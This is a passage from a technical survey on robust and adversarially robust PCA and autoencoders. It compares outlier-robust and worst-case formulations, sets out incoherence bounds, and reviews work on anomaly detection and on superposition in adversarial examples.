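Applied to each sample, with its absolute error as a₀ and the values δ|βₗ| as the other terms, this turns the problem into a weighted ridge regression. The solver alternates between solving that regression and updating the weights. On the wheat data it converged in less than five minutes, whereas a general convex solver had not converged after a day. (Several formulas in the 2025 paper lack a factor of δ, which Vävinggren and colleagues restore.)

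The third step is easy because it holds the adversary fixed, but a real adversary would respond to the new decoder. In the example with points at (3, 0) and (3, 2), take δ = 1.5 and the sparse encoder (0.94, 0). The decoder starts at an angle of 20.3 degrees, with a total worst-case error of 16.35. The third step turns it to 12.5 degrees, which raises the error to 16.52. The best decoder for this encoder is at 18.4 degrees, with an error of 16.33. Averaging the old and new angles gives 16.4 degrees and leaves the error almost unchanged from its starting value. In simulations with larger budgets, Vävinggren and colleagues found that averaging made the objective fall more steadily and end lower.

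The problem as a whole is not convex, and the solver is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum. In the four-point example with k = 2 and δ up to 0.5, the solver in exact arithmetic stays at the diagonal directions where it starts, although the coordinate axes have half the objective value. In this case, solutions for different k agree because of the starting point, not the objective.

### Choosing the budget

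Two thresholds mark the useful range of δ for a single component with a fixed decoder α. Both are adapted from the 2023 regression results of Ribeiro and colleagues.

The lower threshold applies when there are fewer samples than coordinates and the samples are linearly independent. Let ν be the vector that maximises νᵀXᵀα subject to ‖Xν‖∞ ≤ 1. If δ is at most

1/(n‖ν‖∞),

an optimal encoder gives every training sample exactly the code αᵀx, and has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all encoders that do so. Such an encoder needs at most n nonzero weights, so it can already be sparse. The lasso reaches this solution only in the limit of a vanishing penalty.

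The upper threshold is

δ_max = ‖XXᵀα‖∞ / ‖Xᵀα‖₁.

The zero encoder is optimal when δ is at or above this value. This follows from comparing two rates as one weight increases slightly from β = 0. The fastest rate at which the squared error can fall is proportional to the numerator, and the rate at which the adversary's contribution grows is proportional to δ times the denominator. For the points at (3, 0) and (3, 2), δ_max is 3, as in the table.

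Vävinggren and colleagues recommend

δⱼ = δ_max,ⱼ · √(ln d / n),

with a separate δ_max for each component. For 500 samples with 500 coordinates, this is 11% of δ_max. The recommendation borrows its rate from regression, but the regression guarantees do not carry over directly. They assume that the noise in the targets is unrelated to the inputs. In AdvPCA the target is αᵀx, and if α differs from the true direction β*, the error in the target is (α − β*)ᵀx, which depends on the input.

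Vävinggren and colleagues derived a separate bound on the encoder's error for data with one true direction of extra variance. When δ is proportional to 1/√n, every term in the bound vanishes as n grows except one, which persists if the decoder points in the wrong direction. The bound therefore doesn't prove that the method finds the true component. They leave the exact effect of δ to future work.

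### Simulations and wheat genomes

The main experiments used simulated data and the wheat genomes.

| Data | Samples | Coordinates | Components | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sparse direction with extra variance 2.5 | 150 | Varied | 1 | 20 |
| Ten sparse directions with decreasing extra variance | 500 | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Wheat genomes | 504, of which 80% for training | 55,067 | 25 | 10 |

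In the simulations, the data were Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, plus extra variance along single coordinate axes. Ordinary PCA estimates these axes poorly when there are many coordinates. Johnstone and Paul's formula for the high-dimensional limit predicts that, with 150 samples, the cosine of the angle between PCA's direction and the true one is about 0.77 for 150 coordinates and 0.37 for 600. From about 940 coordinates it is zero, meaning that PCA's direction carries no information about the true one. As a control, Vävinggren and colleagues also rotated the data randomly, which makes the true direction dense and removes the advantage of looking for sparse ones.

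They compared AdvPCA with ordinary PCA, with PCA followed by setting all weights below 0.1 to zero, and with the default version of an ℓ1-penalised sparse PCA. They present the simulation results as plots and conclude that AdvPCA works well without tuning. On the wheat data, the recommended δ was about 16% of δ_max. AdvPCA's reconstruction error on held-out lines was about the same as the other methods', and its components were sparser.

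None of the baselines were tuned, so the comparison measures how well each method works with default settings, and a well-chosen ℓ1 penalty might do as well as AdvPCA. The cutoff of 0.1 is also crude for 55,067 markers, because a unit vector can have at most 100 weights that large or larger, and a component spread evenly over all the markers would lose every weight.

AdvPCA was not designed for outliers, and it gives no protection in the example of 100 horizontal points with one outlier on the vertical axis. The two axes have the same ℓ1 norm, so for δ below 0.09 the adversary adds the same amount to the error of each. The best component therefore turns towards the outlier once the outlier reaches a height of 10, as in ordinary PCA.

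## Outlier guarantees and min-max guarantees compared

Every worst-case objective for PCA that uses squared error shares AdvPCA's weakness against distant outliers, because it assumes that the corruption happens after the model is chosen. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe robust statistics and worst-case optimisation as games between a statistician and an adversary. In robust statistics the adversary moves first, so the statistician sees the corrupted data and can try to undo the damage by minimising the loss over possible corrections as well as over models. In worst-case optimisation the adversary moves last, and the statistician minimises the largest loss that the adversary can still cause.

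The calculations below apply this contrast to PCA. Except where a source is named, they are derived here from the definitions in earlier sections.

### Correcting a residual or enlarging it

Let r be a single residual. An outlier method may subtract a correction s from it, at a price of 2λ per unit:

minimise (r − s)² + 2λ|s| over s.

If |r| is at most λ, the best correction is zero and the loss is r². For a larger residual, the best correction leaves a remainder of size λ, and the loss is 2λ|r| − λ². This is the Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. An adversary with budget δ does the opposite:

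max over |s| ≤ δ of (r + s)² = (|r| + δ)².

With a residual of r = 10 and λ = δ = 1, the Huber loss is 19 and the worst-case loss is 121, compared with 100 for PCA's squared error. The slope of the loss, which measures how strongly a sample pulls on the fit, is 2 for the Huber loss, 20 for the squared error and 22 for the worst-case loss. The Huber slope never exceeds 2λ, while the worst-case slope grows with the residual and is always 2δ steeper than the squared error's.

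Several methods for corrupted entries use the Huber loss implicitly. Chen and colleagues' programme for noisy data puts an ℓ1 penalty on the sparse matrix S, and minimising over S leaves a Huber loss on every entry of M − L. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) uses the Huber loss directly, with a nuclear-norm penalty.

The statistician can also correct the data by changing the samples' weights. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result of Jiang and Xie for estimating the centre of a set of numbers. If the weights ωᵢ may take any positive values with Σ1/ωᵢ = n², minimising the weighted squared error over both the weights and the centre gives the median. The same weights turn PCA into the least-distance problem. For a fixed subspace, the best weights are proportional to 1/‖rᵢ‖, and the minimum is

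(‖r₁‖ + … + ‖rₙ‖)²/n².

The worst-case objective with a perturbed target corresponds to weights of 1 + δ/‖rᵢ‖. These never fall below 1, so a distant sample has at least as much weight as it does in PCA.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that optimising for the best distribution instead of the worst recovers many estimators from robust statistics. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) objects that this optimistic approach is not robust in the classical sense and is even the opposite of a robust formulation. Its defenders can therefore argue that it protects against corrupted data only by comparing it with known robust procedures. The objection has some force. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) points out that Huber's regression method has a breakdown point of zero, since a sample with extreme inputs can still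 dominate the fit.

### One distant sample

The table compares the losses on a data set of 100 points on the horizontal axis, each at distance 1 from the origin, and one outlier at (0, a). For each loss, it gives the height a at which the best line changes from horizontal to vertical.

| Loss on each residual | Height that turns the line |
|---|---|
| Squared error (PCA) | 10 |
| Worst-case squared error against the perturbed point, δ = 1 | 16.3 |
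| Huber loss, λ = 1 | 50.5 |
| Huber loss, λ = 0.1 | 95 |
| Distance | 100 |
| Squared error, cut off at 1 | Never |

The last row comes from applying a fixed penalty of 1 to any correction, whatever its size. An outlier with a residual above 1 then has no influence on the fit, but the loss is not convex. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) remarks that non-convex penalties give more robust estimators, but that researchers still study convex ones more because theorems and algorithms for them are easier.

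Worst-case PCA fails for every finite budget. Suppose there are n clean samples of length at most B and one outlier. Some k-dimensional subspace contains the outlier, and its total worst-case error is at most n(B + δ)² + δ². The best subspace must do at least as well. If it leaves the outlier at distance t, its total is at least (t + δ)² + nδ², so

t ≤ √(nB(B + 2δ) + δ²) − δ.

The right-hand side does not depend on how far away the outlier is, so the outlier's angle to the best subspace tends to zero as the outlier moves off to infinity. For n = 100 and B = δ = 1, the bound is 16.3, as shown in the table. A larger δ gives more weight to the sum of distances, but the bound never exceeds nB.

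Measuring reconstruction error against the clean point does not help with outliers either. With an ℓ2 budget, the best projector is the PCA projector. With an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary adds at most dδ² to each sample's loss, while an outlier's squared distance from the subspace has no limit.

The two approaches agree if the error is the distance instead of its square. An ℓ2 adversary can then add exactly δ to the distance between each perturbed point and its reconstruction, for any subspace. The subspace with the smallest total distance to the samples is therefore the min-max solution for every δ. When REAPER's recovery condition holds and the clean samples lie exactly in a subspace, REAPER recovers that subspace, which is also optimal against this adversary.

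### Incoherence and κ pull in opposite directions

PCP needs a subspace that is spread evenly over the coordinates. Awasthi and colleagues observe that their setting instead favours a signal concentrated in a few coordinates. A short calculation expresses this contrast as an inequality.

Let P be the projection onto a k-dimensional subspace of ℝᵈ with incoherence μ, and let eᵢ be the i-th coordinate axis. Candès and colleagues' condition on the column space is ‖Peᵢ‖² ≤ μk/d for every i. Let v be any unit vector in the subspace.

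1. Its i-th entry is vᵀPeᵢ, so no entry exceeds √(μk/d) in absolute value.
2. Its squared entries sum to 1, and this sum is at most the largest absolute entry times ‖v‖₁.
3. Therefore ‖v‖₁ ≥ √(d/(μk)).

For ℓ∞ perturbations, κ is the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace, so

κ ≥ √(d/(μk)).

The next table shows both extremes and a case in between for a single direction in 10,000 dimensions. The fourth column uses the earlier guarantee for ℓ1 regression on a new input, which applies when fewer than d/(2μk) coordinates are wrong.

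| Coordinates over which the direction is evenly spread | μ | κ | Wrong coordinates tolerated | Movement of the projection when δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 4,999 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 49 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

In the first row, half the coordinates can be arbitrarily wrong, but changing each coordinate by 0.01 can move the projection by the full length of a unit data point. In the last row, small changes barely move the projection, but one wrong coordinate destroys the signal.

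The inequality weakens as k grows, but κ is also at least √k. Together the two bounds give κ ≥ (d/μ)^(1/4) for every k, so κ is at least 10 when d = 10,000 and μ = 1. Most incoherent subspaces have a much larger κ. For example, a random direction in 10,000 dimensions has an ℓ1 norm of about 80.

A large μ does not guarantee a small κ. The plane spanned by one coordinate axis and the direction spread evenly over all the other coordinates has μ = d/2 and κ = √d, so it is bad for both kinds of guarantee.

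The inequality concerns a sufficient condition for removing sparse errors, and some subspaces tolerate more errors than the condition guarantees. Let v have one entry of 0.98 and 99 entries of 0.02. Its κ is only 2.96, and μ is 96, so the incoherence guarantee allows no wrong coordinates. But ℓ1 regression recovers an otherwise exact input from any 25 wrong coordinates, because no 25 entries make up half of the ℓ1 norm. The regression is more sensitive than the projector to small changes across all coordinates. If every coordinate rises by δ, the regression's output moves by 50δ, compared with 2.96δ for the projector.

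No method can avoid this price entirely. Suppose an input can have q grossly wrong coordinates and a shift of up to δ in every other coordinate. Take a unit vector v in the subspace, and let m be the absolute value of its (2q + 1)-th largest entry. Choose two clean points on the line through v at a distance of 2δ/m from each other. The adversary can make them look identical:

- Split the 2q largest coordinates of v into two halves. In the first half, overwrite the first point's values with the second's. In the other half, overwrite the second point's values with the first's.
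- Move all other coordinates of both points to the midpoint, which takes a shift of at most δ.

Any reconstruction is then off by at least δ/m for one of the two points. Since 2q + 1 entries of v are at least m in size and v has length 1, m is at most 1/√(2q + 1). The worst-case error is therefore at least

δ√(2q + 1)

for every subspace and every method, linear or not. For q = 50 this is about 10δ, the movement in the middle row of the table.

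The conflict arises only with wrong entries. Outlier pursuit and the filters for contaminated samples do not need a subspace spread evenly over the coordinates, so robustness to wrong samples is compatible with a small κ.

### The methods side by side

The complexity bounds in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors. The symbol n means the size of an n × n matrix in the first two rows and the number of samples in the others.

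| Method | Corruption | Main assumption | Promise | Tolerance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | Wrong entries at random places | Low rank, small μ | Exact clean matrix | A constant share of all entries | An SVD per iteration |
| Alternating projections | Wrong entries at any places | Known rank r, small μ | Clean matrix to any accuracy | 1/(512μr) of each row and column | r²n² |
| Outlier pursuit | Wrong samples | Clean samples fill a subspace evenly | Exact subspace | 9/(121μr) outliers per clean sample | An SVD per iteration |
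| REAPER | Wrong samples | Outliers not too aligned | Exact subspace | Depends on the arrangement | nd² per round |
| Fast filter | Strong contamination | Subgaussian clean data | Nearly the largest variance | ε below a small constant | nd/ε² |
| Robust projection | Small change to every coordinate, in training or at test time | A subspace with small κ fits the data | Error and κ within constant factors of their targets | δ up to order 1/κ for unit-length samples | A semidefinite programme |
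| Shrunken projector | Random noise and an ℓ2 adversary at test time | Gaussian signals, equal variances, large k | Smallest worst-case error of any linear map | The map is zero once δ reaches the signal length | PCA and a formula |
| AdvPCA | Bounded change to the code during fitting | Useful components are sparse | A sparse encoder | No protection from outliers | k regressions and an SVD per iteration |

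In the row for outlier pursuit, μ refers only to the samples.

### What a combined guarantee requires

The two guarantees are easy to combine when the test-time adversary has an ℓ2 budget and the target is the clean point. The adversary adds the same δ² to every projector's error, so users can clean the training data with an outlier method and project new inputs as usual. If a filter returns a direction whose variance is within a fraction γ of the maximum ‖Σ‖, projecting onto it gives an expected worst-case error within γ‖Σ‖ of the best rank-one projector's. An ℓ∞ budget is harder because the learned subspace must also have a small κ.

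The training-time theorem of Awasthi and colleagues is the closest existing result for ℓ∞ budgets, since it covers small changes both in training and at test time. But it does not allow gross outliers, because the denoising step moves each entry by at most δ and so leaves a distant sample almost unchanged.

Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, combine outliers and small changes in the training data. Their adversary first shifts all the samples and then replaces a share ε of them with arbitrary points. After rescaling the clean data to variance 1 in every direction, the average shift along any direction can be at most h. They proved that existing filters for PCA still work if the user raises one tolerance parameter. The share of the largest variance lost is of order

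γ + h²/ε,

where γ is the loss from outliers alone.

The second term arises because an adversary can concentrate the shifts on a small share of the samples. Moving a share ε of the samples by h/ε each uses the whole budget and adds h²/ε to the variance. With ε = 1% and h = 0.02, this adds 0.04. The theorem requires h to be below √ε, which is 0.1 in this example.

The guarantee does not improve when κ is small. A shift of δ in every coordinate can move all the samples by √d·δ along the evenly spread direction, so the theorem covers ℓ∞ shifts only up to √(ε/d). For d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, this limit is 0.001. Without outliers, the earlier theorem for Gaussian data allows shifts of order 1/κ, which can be far larger. The filter also does not control the κ of the high-variance direction it returns.

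Two other papers combine outliers with small errors in training. *RANSAC Revisited* aims for a subspace error proportional to the Gaussian noise and independent of the outliers. Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, study how to detect whether a small share α of the samples lies on a hidden subspace of fixed dimension k. Their algorithm uses on the order of 1/α samples and looks for k + 1 of them that are nearly linearly dependent. It still works when an adversary moves every sample by a small constant fraction of its length, but it only detects that a subspace exists and does not bound reconstruction error.

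The closest theory for training outliers followed by a test-time shift concerns prediction rather than reconstruction. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) treat the two corruptions separately. They first replace the test-time adversary with an equivalent penalty on the weights of a linear model, then minimise the penalised loss, using a robust mean estimate wherever the algorithm needs an average over clean samples. With about d/ε samples, the resulting worst-case loss is within order √ε of the optimum.

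A single adversary should not represent both training outliers and test-time shifts. In an earlier formulation that does this, when the test-time shift shrinks to zero, the method fits only the 1 − ε share of training samples with the largest losses, so it keeps the outliers and drops the samples that fit best.

Their theorem does not cover squared error. It limits only the average distance that the test distribution moves, so an adversary can move a few points very far. Moving a share p of the points by w/p each keeps the average at w but adds about w²/p to the mean squared error, which grows without limit as p shrinks. The same adversary can raise the average unsquared distance to a subspace by at most w. But the theorem does not apply to that loss either, because it covers only convex losses of a single linear prediction, and choosing a projector is not a convex problem.

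Outside PCA, *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) also considers combined corruption, with outliers in the training data and a test population that mixes the same subgroups in different proportions. PCA with an ℓ∞ budget still needs a filter that searches only among subspaces with small κ. Such a filter might be modeled on the filters for sparse means, which already restrict their search to sparse directions. None of the results above proves that it would return a projector with both a small κ and a small error on the clean data.

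## Nonlinear autoencoders: what carries over

Replacing the two linear maps with neural networks lets an autoencoder fit curved structure in the data, but most of the linear proofs no longer apply. The output need not be the nearest point in a subspace, and training can stop at a local minimum. A short code also no longer limits what the network can reproduce, because a single number can mark a position on a curve, and a flexible enough decoder can pass that curve through every training point, including the outliers. On the 100 horizontal points and their one outlier, such a network has zero error under any reconstruction loss, so a more robust loss does not help. Some linear findings carry over in practice. For example, jittering also lowered the worst-case error of U-nets.

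### Splitting the data inside an autoencoder

Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, kept PCP's split of the data but replaced the nuclear norm with the reconstruction error of a deep autoencoder. With encoder E and decoder D, the problem is to

minimise ‖L − D(E(L))‖ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = X.

When entire samples are corrupted, the sum of the lengths of the samples' error vectors replaces the ℓ1 norm, as in outlier pursuit. Training starts with S = 0 and repeats three steps.

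1. Set L = X − S and train the autoencoder on L.
2. Replace L with its reconstruction and set S = X − L.
3. Move every entry of S towards zero by λ, stopping at zero.

The third step applies the correction that yields the Huber loss, so each entry the network trains on next is within λ of its current reconstruction.

The encoder receives the cleaned data L, whereas the linear autoencoder with absolute error has to compute clean codes from corrupted inputs. But the method has no guarantee like PCP's. PCP's nuclear norm penalizes L itself, while the reconstruction error is zero for any L that the network can reproduce. If the network can fit X itself, S = 0 is optimal for every λ, so users have to limit the network's capacity and tune λ. Zhou and Paffenroth also had no proof that the training converges.

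In their first experiment, they flipped between 10 and 350 of the 784 pixels in each MNIST image. They compressed each image to 49 numbers, using either an ordinary autoencoder or the robust one, and trained a standard classifier on those numbers. With 80 to 300 flipped pixels, the classifier's error rate was up to 30% higher with the ordinary autoencoder than with the robust one. With fewer or more flipped pixels, the two did about equally well.

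The second experiment mixed 4,859 images of the digit 4 with 265 images of other digits. The robust autoencoder reached an F1 score of 0.64 in finding the other digits, compared with 0.37 for Isolation Forest, a method that separates points by random splits. The F1 score combines the share of flagged images that are real outliers with the share of outliers found. Zhou and Paffenroth used the true labels to tune both methods, which a user without labels could not do. They also did not include an ordinary autoencoder in the comparison, so the experiment does not show how much the robust autoencoder's split of the data contributed.

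*Blind Image Denoising and Inpainting Using Robust Hadamard Autoencoders* (2021) points out that the method cannot clean new data without retraining. To address this, it proposes a network that takes the corrupted image as its input. *Probabilistic Robust Autoencoders for Outlier Detection* (2021) instead splits whole samples into inliers and outliers during training.

### A subspace-recovery layer

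Least-distance methods also have a nonlinear version. *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2019) starts with the linear case. It proves that if the loss is the sum of the unsquared lengths of the residuals, the best linear autoencoder is the orthogonal projector onto a least-distance subspace. The autoencoder therefore inherits whatever robustness that subspace has.

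This does not carry over to deep networks. Lai and colleagues trained two ordinary deep autoencoders, one with squared and one with unsquared error lengths, and found them about equally poor at detecting outliers. They attribute this to the network's flexibility and to the fact that scaling all samples to length 1, the usual remedy in the linear case, can badly distort a curved surface.

Their alternative is to look for a subspace inside the network. The encoder maps each sample x to a long vector of features z. A matrix A with ten rows compresses z to a code Az, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂. The loss is

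Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖ + λ₁ Σ‖zᵢ − AᵀAzᵢ‖ + λ₂‖AAᵀ − I‖².

The second term is the least-distance objective applied to the features, and the third keeps AᵀA close to an orthogonal projector. The recommended algorithm takes a separate gradient step for each term, so it does not need λ₁ and λ₂. The steps for the last two terms change only A. If they also changed the encoder, training could lower the second term by shrinking all the features.

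The experiments used three image collections and two document collections. In each test, one class supplied the inliers, and other classes supplied between 0.1 and 0.9 outliers per inlier. The new method had the best scores in most cases, especially with many outliers. Isolation Forest matched it on two of the image collections but did poorly on documents. Linear subspace recovery and a convolutional autoencoder designed for sparse corrupted entries were both ineffective on these data.

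The narrow layer was essential. Lai and colleagues tested the method with the layer keeping all 1,152 features, on one image collection with one outlier for every two inliers. A randomly chosen outlier then had a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen inlier only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They leave guarantees for the full network to future work. The method is meant for contaminated training data, and on clean training data it works like an ordinary autoencoder.

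### Distant anomalies with no reconstruction error

Both designs flag a sample as anomalous if the network reconstructs it poorly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that this test can fail completely for PCA and linear autoencoders, even when the training data contain no anomalies. The projector P leaves every point of the principal subspace unchanged, however far the point is from the training data. If the training data are the 100 horizontal points, for example, the point (1,000,000, 0) has zero reconstruction error.

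Robust training, for instance with outlier pursuit, does not help, because the true subspace extends just as far.

Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can fail in a similar way. Far enough out in a given direction, no further units switch on or off, so the network acts as a linear map plus a constant. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data and found regions of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, which makes this less likely, but a sigmoid network trained on two clusters also had low reconstruction error in a region between them.

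They then trained convolutional autoencoders with two-dimensional codes on MNIST digits. To find anomalies, they decoded points across the code space and measured how well the network reconstructed the resulting images.

| Training digits | Error of the constructed anomaly | Smallest error of any training image |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

(The paper calls these mean squared errors, but pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot have a mean squared error above 1, so the reported numbers are probably sums over pixels.) The first anomaly has a code outside the range of the training codes and does not look like any digit. The second has a code where the two classes meet and mixes features of 0 and 1. Checking how far a code is from the training codes might catch the first but would probably miss the second.

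These examples prove that such failures exist, but not that they are common. Bouman and Heskes found them only for some choices of digits and random starting weights, and a region of low error could disappear from one training epoch to the next. Another region of low error contained an unusual but valid 1. A two-dimensional code also reconstructs real digits poorly, which makes it easier for an artificial image to have a lower reconstruction error than a real one. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained network for such anomalies before relying on it, using gradient methods if the code has many dimensions.

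### Measuring and using robust reconstruction

Deep networks have no counterpart to the exact dual formula for linear autoencoders, so researchers usually estimate their worst-case error with gradient attacks. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found that layers with near-zero singular values can weaken these gradients so much that standard evaluations overstate an autoencoder's robustness. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the attack failed to find the most damaging perturbations.

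A small worst-case reconstruction error does not guarantee that a later processing step is robust. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample for an autoencoder that cleans inputs before they reach a classifier. The clean reconstruction error is zero and the adversarial one is of order 1/n, yet an attack raises the classification loss from nearly zero to a large value. The data are well-separated points, and the classifier is confident at exactly those points but wrong close by.

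The example depends on a very sensitive classifier. Suppose instead that moving the classifier's input by one unit changes its loss by at most M. An attack then raises the average loss by at most M times the square root of the worst-case squared reconstruction error. If M is moderate, a small reconstruction error therefore keeps this increase small.

Liu and colleagues recommend training the autoencoder with a contrastive loss, which is low if a perturbed input's code points in nearly the same direction as the clean input's code and in a different direction from the codes of other inputs. They prove that this loss limits the damage to a classifier that works on the codes, but the theorem also assumes a limit on the classifier's sensitivity. The comparison with reconstruction error is uneven because the negative example has no such limit. The bound also requires codes of a fixed length, because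 the contrastive loss does not depend on their length.

### More features than dimensions

A nonlinear autoencoder can store more features than its code has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a small model of this effect that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The input x has 100 features, most of them usually zero. A matrix W compresses x to 20 numbers, and the output is

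ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

A linear autoencoder of this size can preserve only 20 directions. The ReLU model can give each feature its own direction in the code, although the directions overlap. The overlaps cause little interference because few features are active at once, and negative values in b suppress most of it. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

An adversary can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up. Gorton and Lewis measure overlap by the number of features per dimension, ‖W‖² divided by 20, with ‖W‖ the Frobenius norm. (Their printed formula divides by the symbol for the number of features.) The operator norm of WᵀW, its largest eigenvalue, is at least the number of features per dimension, because the eigenvalues add up to ‖W‖² and at most 20 of them are nonzero. With five features per dimension, some ℓ2 perturbations therefore move the values entering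 the ReLU by at least five times their own length, whereas an orthogonal projector never lengthens a perturbation. The ReLU can block part of this movement, so the number of features per dimension does not fully determine the damage.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. They attacked each model with a single gradient step, 10% as long as the average input. The rarer the features, the more they overlapped and the more damage the attack did, except for a dip where features formed pairs with opposite directions. The ReLU may explain the dip, because an active feature pushes its partner's output below zero, where small changes have no effect.

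The reverse experiment trained models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced both the damage from attacks and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models were often more robust than the overlap between their features would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

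The evidence from a larger network is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which have a long code with few active entries, to reconstruct the internal activations of the image classifier ResNet18. Reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained versions, which they interpret as a sign of less overlap, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

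In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers with a narrow linear layer. The input consists of several groups of numbers, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. Let W be the encoder and v₁, v₂, … the class directions in the code. A perturbation e changes the score of class 2 relative to class 1 by (v₂ − v₁)ᵀWe, so the best ℓ2 attack is proportional to Wᵀ(v₂ − v₁). Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction.

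This agreement is weak evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability, since the formula holds for any linear encoder. In a 2026 replication, attacks matched the formula even when the classes did not overlap, but those attacks failed to change the prediction. The effect of overlap on accuracy under attack is more informative. The table gives this accuracy as a percentage for layers with two and five dimensions.

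| Classes per dimension | Original, two dimensions | Replication, two dimensions | Original, five dimensions | Replication, five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The replication's longer training and stronger attack may explain the differences, but accuracy falls steadily in every column. Stevinson and colleagues also report that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded with one class per dimension. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 92%, unless that figure includes perturbations that changed the correct class.

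Stevinson and colleagues argue that features that are often active together move apart, which reduces interference. The replication found this only in layers that were wide enough, while in narrower layers such features merged onto a shared direction. Both studies found that stronger correlations make independently trained models more alike, so attacks transfer between them more often. In the original experiments, the transfer rate rose from 18% for uncorrelated inputs to 94% for the most strongly correlated ones.

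Stevinson and colleagues obtained similar results when they added a narrow layer to a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. But they found that a network can be vulnerable even when its features don't overlap. A network that had learned modular addition stored its features in orthogonal directions, yet small perturbations changed its answers.

It is also unclear whether adversarial training generally reduces overlap. In late 2025, Bereska and colleagues reported that it can make a network more robust while increasing its number of effective features, which is the number of neurons the network would need to store its features without interference. This number rose for simple tasks in networks with spare capacity and fell when capacity was limited. Gorton and Lewis's toy models, with five times as many features as dimensions, resemble the second case.
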